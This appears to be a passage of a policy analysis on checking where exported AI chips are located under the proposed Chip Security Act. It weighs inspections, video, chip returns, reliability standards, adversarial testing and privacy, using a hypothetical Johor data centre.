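If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in Johor are fakes, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including one. If only 100 are fakes, the inspector needs a sample of more than 300 for the same chance. The inspector should spread the sample over as many servers as possible, because a smuggler is likely to replace whole servers. These figures hold only if the inspector picks the sample and can recognise a fake, and the check covers only the day of the visit.

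### Inspecting by video

Video costs less and allows more frequent checks. The verifier can install fixed cameras, or ask an employee to carry a camera around the data centre and follow instructions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to watch nuclear material when its inspectors are away.

Video evidence could be staged or generated with AI. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest making unpredictable requests during a live call, such as asking someone to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. Fixed cameras could each have another camera in view, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other. The cameras could also sign their footage to show which device recorded it.

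These precautions make a fake harder to produce, but an employee could still show the auditor replicas like those in the Super Micro allegations. A live test of a working server would help here too.

Avellar and Grunewald also want the footage to include its location and time. If the camera gets these from GPS, they add little to the chip's own satellite report, because one transmitter in the building could give both devices the same false position. The verifier would do better to ask the employee to start filming outside, show the surrounding streets, and then go in without a break in the video.

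Nuclear inspectors have also learned that checking a declared site can miss activity elsewhere. The IAEA's early safeguards focused on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The equivalent mistake for chips would be to count the servers in Johor correctly but never ask about a second delivery that went to a warehouse.

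### Asking for a chip back

Under a proposal for random return requests, BIS would name a few serial numbers and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office, where staff would examine and return them. This would require no site visits, cameras or landmarks, but the offices would need secure storage and people who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

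Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would add little to a data centre's work, because operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the Johor data centre would replace 45 chips a year.

The method takes much less extra work to detect large diversions than small ones. By the formula for inspections, 30 requests would probably expose the loss of 1,000 chips, and would add two-thirds to the normal number of removals. Finding a loss of 100 chips with similar confidence would take more than 300 requests, about seven times the normal number of removals.

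Meeting the deadline doesn't prove that the chip was in Malaysia when the request arrived, either. A flight from southern China takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring back one chip and hand it to a courier in Johor the next morning. It would be much harder to remove 30 chips from servers in use and bring them back on time without customs officers noticing, so BIS could send its requests in batches.

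### When two checks fail together

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of each method on its own, giving on-site inspections, random returns and timed replies a high rating and the two kinds of video check a medium one. A verifier who combines methods also has to consider what could defeat several of them at once.

| Check | What could defeat it along with a signed satellite report | What else could defeat it |
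|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A copied key | An attacker in control of the landmark, or a faster link than the rule assumes |
| Compute-zone label | A dishonest operator | A label that nobody has updated |
| Video with GPS-stamped footage | A false satellite signal in the building | Staged racks or generated video |
| On-site inspection | A copied key, if the inspector relies on it | Replicas, impostors, or removal after the visit |
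| Random return | A copied key, if the embassy relies on it | A quick delivery from across the border, or a swapped serial number |

Events that disable several checks at once also produce false alerts. A power cut, for example, stops both the satellite report and the timed reply, but an inspector can still count the chips during the outage.

The chip's key is the most serious weakness that checks can share, because someone with a copy can answer for a chip that is no longer there. A satellite report and a timed reply share this weakness when both are signed with the key. Pairing the timed reply with an on-site inspection avoids the shared weakness, as long as the inspector tests the hardware without using the key.

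Suppose that each check misses 10 per cent of diverted chips while the key is safe, and that these misses are independent. If the holder has copied the key, both signed checks miss every diverted chip, while the inspection still misses only 10 per cent. Let *k* be the chance that the holder has copied the key. The chance that both checks in a pair miss a diverted chip is then

Shared key: k + (1 − k) × 0.1 × 0.1

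Separate evidence: [k + (1 − k) × 0.1] × 0.1

| Chance that the holder has copied the key | Satellite report and timed reply both miss | Timed reply and inspection both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The two pairs miss the same share of diversions if nobody has copied the key. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has, the first pair misses four times as many diversions as the second, and adding a third check signed with the same key could not bring its miss rate below 5 per cent. The bottom row matters most for a shipment as valuable as the one in Johor, because its holder has a strong incentive to copy the keys. If the holder did so, the verifier would depend entirely on the inspector.

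## Writing a reliability standard and testing against it

A regulator who combined satellite reports, timed replies and inspections in Johor would still have to decide how reliable the combination must be. The Chip Security Act calls for "reliable verification", and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version as adding "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Commerce Department recommend mechanisms that are effective, feasible and cost-effective. None of these phrases is specific enough for an engineer to design a receiver to meet it, or for a laboratory to fail a receiver that falls short.

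No established standard seems to cover the whole route from satellite signal to verifier's judgement. FIPS 140-3 covers the module that holds the key, and *V-GAP* is only a proposal. A European standard for road vehicles, EN 16803, includes tests of satellite receivers under jamming and spoofing, but not of whether a receiver is beside a particular chip. A standard for chips would have to specify at least:

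- the claim that a report supports, and how large an error would make it false;
- how often a chip reports, and how long it may stay silent;
- the highest acceptable rates of false alerts and missed diversions;
- what ties the receiver to the chip;
- what an attacker in the tests may spend and touch;
- what happens after a repair, a software update or the chip's retirement.

Maarten Bron of Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted a decommissioned chip's identifiers could in theory use them to give a processor a false history. The verifier therefore has to cancel a chip's key when the operator scraps the chip.

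### Measures from aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) judges satellite navigation by four measures. Accuracy is the margin of error that holds for the position 95 per cent of the time. Integrity is how far users can trust the system to warn them in time whenever the error is too large. Continuity is the chance that the system keeps working throughout an operation that has begun, and availability is the share of the time that it meets the other three requirements.

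Two figures make integrity measurable. The alert limit is the largest error the user can tolerate without a warning, and the time to alert is the longest acceptable delay before the warning. The table gives ICAO's figures for an approach in which satellites guide the aircraft horizontally but not vertically, with illustrative equivalents for Johor.

| Measure | Aircraft approach | Chips in Johor |
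|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 220 metres, 95% of the time | 50 metres, 95% of the time |
| Alert limit | 556 metres | 200 metres for the site, 500 kilometres for forbidden countries |
| Time to alert | 10 seconds | 7 days |
| Integrity | At most a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of a larger error without a timely warning | A maximum share of missed diversions |
| Continuity | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of interruption per hour | A maximum chance that a chip which reports today then goes silent for a week |
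| Availability | At least 99% | At least 99% of daily reports, for each chip |

Aircraft receivers also calculate a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew has to treat the system as unavailable and navigate by other means. A chip rule could copy this. A fix with a protection level of 300 metres would not count towards the site claim, but it would still support the claim that the chip is not in China.

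The last row says "for each chip" because average availability across a fleet can be high even if some chips never report. A fleet has 99 per cent availability if every chip misses three or four days a year, but also if 9,900 chips always report and the other 100, which could already be in China, never do.

ICAO's integrity figure does not hold when a chip's holder is dishonest. It assumes that satellites fail rarely and seldom together, so a receiver can compare their signals and reject any that disagrees with the rest. A spoofer can make all the signals agree, which keeps the protection level small however wrong the position is. A regulator can use the aviation measures to control false alerts at honest sites, but has to measure missed diversions some other way.

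### Resilience levels for receivers

The US Department of Homeland Security's Resilient PNT (positioning, navigation and timing) Conformance Framework deals with interference more directly. This voluntary guidance, meant mainly for critical infrastructure such as power grids and telephone networks, grades equipment by how well it copes with a threat.

| Level | What the equipment does |
|---|---|
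| 1 | Recovers after the threat has gone |
| 2 | Keeps giving a position or time during the threat, though the error may grow without limit |
| 3 | Keeps the error within a known limit during the threat |
| 4 | Works through the threat with no loss of performance |

An honest data centre in Gdansk might need only level 1, because if someone else's spoofer disturbed its receivers for two days and they recovered on the third, no chip would come near a seven-day limit. A power grid needs a higher level because it depends on exact time every second.

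The levels are meant for equipment whose owner wants it to work. A level 4 receiver needs different kinds of source to compare, but the holder of a chip may control all of them. The holder could also move the chips out of Johor and leave the receiver there, still working perfectly.

The engineering association IEEE has been developing a standard for resilient receivers as project P1952. The P marks a project, not an approved standard, so a regulator would have to check its status before citing it in a rule.

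### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, grades the capability an attacker needs rather than the interference. Evaluators give points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the easiest successful attack requires. A product needs at least 10 points to count as resisting even a basic attacker, and at least 25 for the highest rating.

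The example below scores two attempts to spoof an ordinary civilian receiver, the first by a stranger outside the fence and the second by the chip's holder. The scores are rough judgements, not a laboratory's assessment.

| Factor | Possible points | Stranger | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0–19 | 1 (up to a week) | 1 |
| Skill | 0–8 | 3 (proficient) | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0–11 | 0 (public) | 0 |
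| Access | 0–10 | 10 (difficult) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 4 (specialised) | 4 |
| Total | | 18 | 8 |

The same receiver earns a middle rating with 18 points and no rating with 8. A certificate is therefore of little use to a chip verifier unless the evaluators assumed that the attacker controls the building.

The score also describes only one successful attack, whereas a smuggler may need 10,000 successes. Smartcard evaluators deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. A chip standard should do the same, because repeating an attack may take only a minute even if finding it took a year.

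Nor do the points reflect what the holder stands to gain or lose. Suppose that diverting one chip brings a gain of *g*, that an attack costs *F* to develop plus *c* for each of *N* chips, and that the authorities will catch the holder with probability *p* and impose a penalty *L*. Diversion pays if

N·g > F + N·c + p·L

If a holder diverts 10,000 chips at a gain of $10,000 each, and the attack costs $1 million to develop and $100 a chip to repeat, the holder spends $2 million to gain $100 million. Even with a 90 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to reach about $109 million to make the diversion unprofitable. A large cloud company has that much to lose, but a shell company doesn't, so the attack itself would have to cost $100 million to deter a shell company.

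### Detection goals from nuclear safeguards

Of these bodies, only the IAEA designs its measures on the assumption that a site's operator may be cheating. It sets goals for how much missing material matters, and how quickly and with what probability inspectors should detect the loss. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require. Inspectors should detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, and the agency's planners treat a 90 per cent chance of detection as high.

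The threshold of 100 chips within seven days is a goal of the same form. Nobody can switch off a diverted chip, but the time limit is still useful because it limits how often a smuggler can divert more. If a distributor diverts 500 chips a week, it will have diverted 500 by the time a verifier notices after one week, or 6,500 if the verifier takes 13 weeks.

The comparison has limits. Plutonium usually needs further work before it can be used in a weapon, and the IAEA bases its deadlines on how long that takes, whereas a diverted chip works as soon as somebody installs it. Inspectors can identify plutonium by its radiation, but a chip verifier relies on keys and labels that a holder may be able to copy. The IAEA also has rights of access under agreements with states, while an American inspector in Malaysia depends on licence terms and local cooperation.

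According to Avellar and Grunewald, after the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme, it began to base its checks on everything it knew about a state, instead of applying the same formula to every facility. A chip standard could likewise require stricter checks for a six-month-old distributor than for an established cloud company with the same receivers.

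### Minimum requirements for three uses

The table lists requirements based on these measures for the three uses of a report: as a lead for investigators, a condition of a licence, and a trigger for automatic restriction. The figures are a proposal for discussion and do not come from any law or existing standard. They apply to a site of 10,000 chips and assume a gain of $10,000 per diverted chip.

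| Requirement | Lead | Licence condition | Automatic restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of daily reports, for each chip | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| False alerts a year | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Missed diversions when the holder attacks | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Binding | The chip signs the fix | The chip times the receiver's answers, and an inspector seals the antenna | Receiver and chip share an enclosure that reacts to tampering, and an inspector seals the antenna |
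| Cost to defeat for one chip | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost to defeat for the whole site | $10,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Silence | Prompts a question | Timed reply by day three, inspection if there is none by day five | Chip runs for 30 days, during which an inspector can renew its permission |

The first column is lenient because the verifier loses little by being wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are not where they should be and the system finds half of them, one alert in three would still be correct even with 100 false alerts. Even so, a $200 spoofer used against a single shared roof antenna would make the system fail the site requirement.

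Under a licence condition, an attack can cost less than the diversion earns and diversion can still be deterred, because the licence holder also risks a penalty. If the attack costs $10 million for the site and the chance of being caught is 90 per cent, the formula requires a penalty of $100 million, or $10,000 a chip. The Commerce Department could ask a new company for a refundable deposit of that size, so that even a shell company would have something to lose. Many honest start-ups couldn't afford the deposit, which would equal a third of the price of each $30,000 chip.

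When restriction is automatic, the location check may be the only thing keeping a smuggler from using a chip, so defeating it should cost at least as much as the chip is worth to the smuggler. The row for silent chips is the hardest to fill in, because letting them run helps smugglers, while stopping them at once lets anyone with a jammer shut chips down. A 30-day delay that an inspector can renew reduces both problems, but it gives a smuggler a month of computing.

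### What 299 successful tests prove

If a system fails with probability *f*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A laboratory that sees no failures in 299 tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures |
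|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The laboratory has to fix the number of tests before it starts. It can't run 299, see a failure and then keep testing until the result looks acceptable. If it wants to allow one failure and make the same claim, it needs 473 tests.

A system that is only moderately better than required will often fail such a test. With a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, a system has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. It would need a failure rate of about 0.035 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

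It is even harder to show that chips meet the limit of one false shutdown a year among 10,000 chips. That would take about 30,000 chip-years without a false shutdown, which means running all 10,000 chips for three years, but the amendment gives the Commerce Department one year to finish its rules.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent, and 299 fixes from chips that share an antenna are far from independent. At the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, each site is worth at most ten independent tests, so 299 tests would require at least 30 sites. Those sites should differ in ways that affect reception, such as roof material, cabling, cooling and the surrounding city, because results from 30 new buildings in Virginia would be weak evidence of reliability in an old warehouse in Johor.

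### Testing against an attacker

None of this gives a failure rate under attack, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Suppose a laboratory tries ten known kinds of spoofing 299 times each, and the receiver detects all 2,990 attempts. That is good evidence about those ten methods, but a holder who finds an eleventh may succeed every time.

Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus gave Semiconductor Engineering an example of how the setting can affect a chip's location estimate. A chip can estimate its location by timing replies from Google's servers. In a private data centre, the operator can supply imitation servers, and the chip will calculate that it is 5 milliseconds from Google. Authenticating the servers solves that problem, but a laboratory that tested the chip only on the public internet would miss it.

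Adversarial testing therefore has to be separate from reliability testing, and it produces a different kind of result. An independent team should get what a holder would have, including a private building, spare chips and receivers, the service manual and a realistic budget. The team tries to get the verifier to accept a false report, and then to repeat the attack for 100 chips. The laboratory records how much time and money each stage took, and whether the verifier noticed. If the team gives up after six months and $1 million, that shows one capable team failed with those resources, but it doesn't prove that nobody could succeed.

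The verifier's staff need testing as well. With the operator's agreement, the team could move a few chips without telling the people who read the reports. Even if a receiver flags every move, the system may still miss a diversion because someone dismissed the alert as a cable fault.

The tests would need repeating after every significant software change, and at least once a year, because radio equipment gets cheaper and attack methods spread. The tester shouldn't work for the chip's maker or holder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit outside auditors for export checks, but no such accreditation exists yet. A laboratory could publish the cost of a successful attack so that regulators can compare products, but share the method only with the manufacturer and the regulator.

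### Is an imperfect check worth having?

In its discussion of delay-based checks, IAPS compares imperfect tracking to an email spam filter, which is worth having even though it stops crude messages and misses sophisticated ones. Avellar and Grunewald likewise argue that a check people can evade can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive.

The comparison with spam filters is fair when location reports are used to find leads, because some smugglers will be careless and catching even a few helps investigators. It is less convincing when the reports are a licence condition. An accepted location report counts in the licence holder's favour, whereas nobody treats a message that gets through a spam filter as proof that its sender is honest. Spam also comes in vast quantities from people who each make little effort, while a single diverted shipment can be worth hundreds of millions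 of dollars, enough to justify a great deal of effort.

IAPS expects that an imperfect check would probably deter even covert adversaries, because they would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time. This argument is reasonable for delay-based checks, since network delays change from hour to hour. It is weaker for satellite reports, because an installed server is supposed to stay still, so a spoofer can report the same coordinates in Johor for years.

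Scale is another argument for deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that software checks would strongly deter large data centres because they would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. That holds if every chip needs its own attack. If the chips share an antenna, the largest sites take the least effort per chip to spoof, which is why the requirements table has separate rows for the chip and the site.

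Critics reply that mandatory tracking could create a false sense of security, because officials might trust coordinates that a smuggler had faked. That risk depends on which other checks officials drop. Suppose BIS can inspect 20 of 100 sites a year. If it picks them at random, a smuggler has a 20 per cent chance of a visit. That chance falls to zero for a smuggler with a flawless false signal if every inspector goes to sites with alerts. Reserving half the visits for random sites would raise it to 10 per cent. BIS would be tempted to economise because it is short of resources. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million requested for it in 2027 would not fully close the gap.

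Congress could also reduce the risk by making delay-based checks the default and requiring companies to justify any replacement in writing. The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 offers a precedent. It directs NIST to set minimum security requirements for connected devices that federal agencies use, and it allows waivers. Such a default suits a licence condition meant to keep chips out of forbidden countries, though a site with no internet connection would need a written exception and more inspections. Delay-based checks can't confirm a building's address, so an exporter who has to prove the site should be able to add GPS while keeping those checks. The default would not be enough for automatic restriction, because the holder might have copied the keys.

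### "Untested" and its remedies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) called the bill's mechanisms untested and warned that rushing to require unproven features could damage trust in American chips.

In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that endorsed the bill, responds that the trade associations' position is a Catch-22. According to the group, they want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it, but oppose the deployment that would validate it. The group also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to the prototypes on H100 chips.

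Both sides have a point, but they are arguing about different things. A prototype is good evidence that the system is feasible, meaning that a company can build it. It doesn't show how often the system would wrongly flag an honest customer, or what a smuggler would have to pay to defeat it. On the separate question of cost, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that ping-based checks were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae. All this evidence concerns software that times replies, however, and it is fair to call satellite receivers beside AI chips in working data halls "untested".

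The way out of the Catch-22 is to rely on the reports more as evidence of their reliability grows. A regulator could start by treating them as leads, which requires only modest reliability, and collect failure rates from real sites. It could make the reports a licence condition once they had passed both kinds of test. Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which could supply much of the data on failures that occur without an attack, if Nvidia published it. Automatic restriction would have to wait much longer, given the lack of testing.

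Supporters also reply that nobody has to use location technology. CAIS Action Fund notes that operators of "air-gapped" sites, which have no outside network connection, could rely on audits or certifications instead. That is true of the bill's text and answers the complaint that such sites could never comply. But Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill's audits need only be "periodic", not random or unannounced. A holder who knows the date can prepare for it. An annual audit may also leave a diversion undiscovered for almost 12 months, far beyond the seven-day limit. If the department accepts audits on easier terms than location reports, smugglers will choose audits. The department should hold every option to the same limits for missed diversions and time to alert, with looser limits only where the holder or the destination poses less risk.

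Demanding perfect evidence can also do harm, because an honest operator in Johor may then get no chips at all. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, among others, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This risk is a reason to accept a moderately reliable licence condition, but not one that a $200 device can defeat.

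### Who learns where the chips are

A location system also creates a record that other people may want. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that America and its allies would use the same chips. An adversary who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where the chips operate in sensitive government and military facilities. The location of a large commercial data centre is seldom secret, but how many chips it holds and when they arrived may be.

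CAIS Action Fund considers these fears exaggerated. Chip makers already collect data on power use and temperature, which can reveal more about a customer's work than an approximate location does, and the group says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But it assumes a timed check that places a chip within about 50 miles. A satellite fix can identify the building, so the comparison with power and temperature data is less reassuring for satellite fixes. The group's claim that companies would keep the data is also too strong, because the June amendment lets the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip.

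IAPS says the mechanisms it describes would let owners make claims that others can verify, and would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's cooperation. It concedes that finer location data may raise privacy problems. The simplest remedy is to send no more detail than the claim needs. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland. For that purpose, a chip could omit its coordinates and report only that it is outside every forbidden country.

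This weakens security, because a verifier who sees only "yes" or "no" can't look for jumps, suspicious accuracy or two sites with identical coordinates. As a compromise, the operator could keep the full fixes encrypted for 60 days and release them if an alert leads to an investigation. The chip would sign each fix when it made it, so the operator couldn't rewrite the record afterwards. Military facilities could rely on inspections alone, so that their chips leave no location record on a network.

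Any central registry needs stronger protection than the individual reports, because one breach would expose every site. The department could split the decryption key among several officials so that, for example, three out of five had to cooperate to open the full record. An inspector in Johor would need only the serial numbers for Johor. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill directed the commerce secretary to ensure that required mechanisms didn't introduce exploitable weaknesses. A standard could test for such weaknesses by having the attacking team try to steal the location data as well as falsify it.

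The ability to shut chips down remotely raises a different danger. CAIS Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* one, so a company could still add one voluntarily. Tao Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that verification doesn't really add a new way to attack a chip, but that remote shutdown could. An intruder who took control of a shutdown system could stop the chips working, whereas stolen location reports would reveal where they had been. The requirements for automatic restriction therefore have to cover the security of the command that triggers it as well as the accuracy of the reported location.
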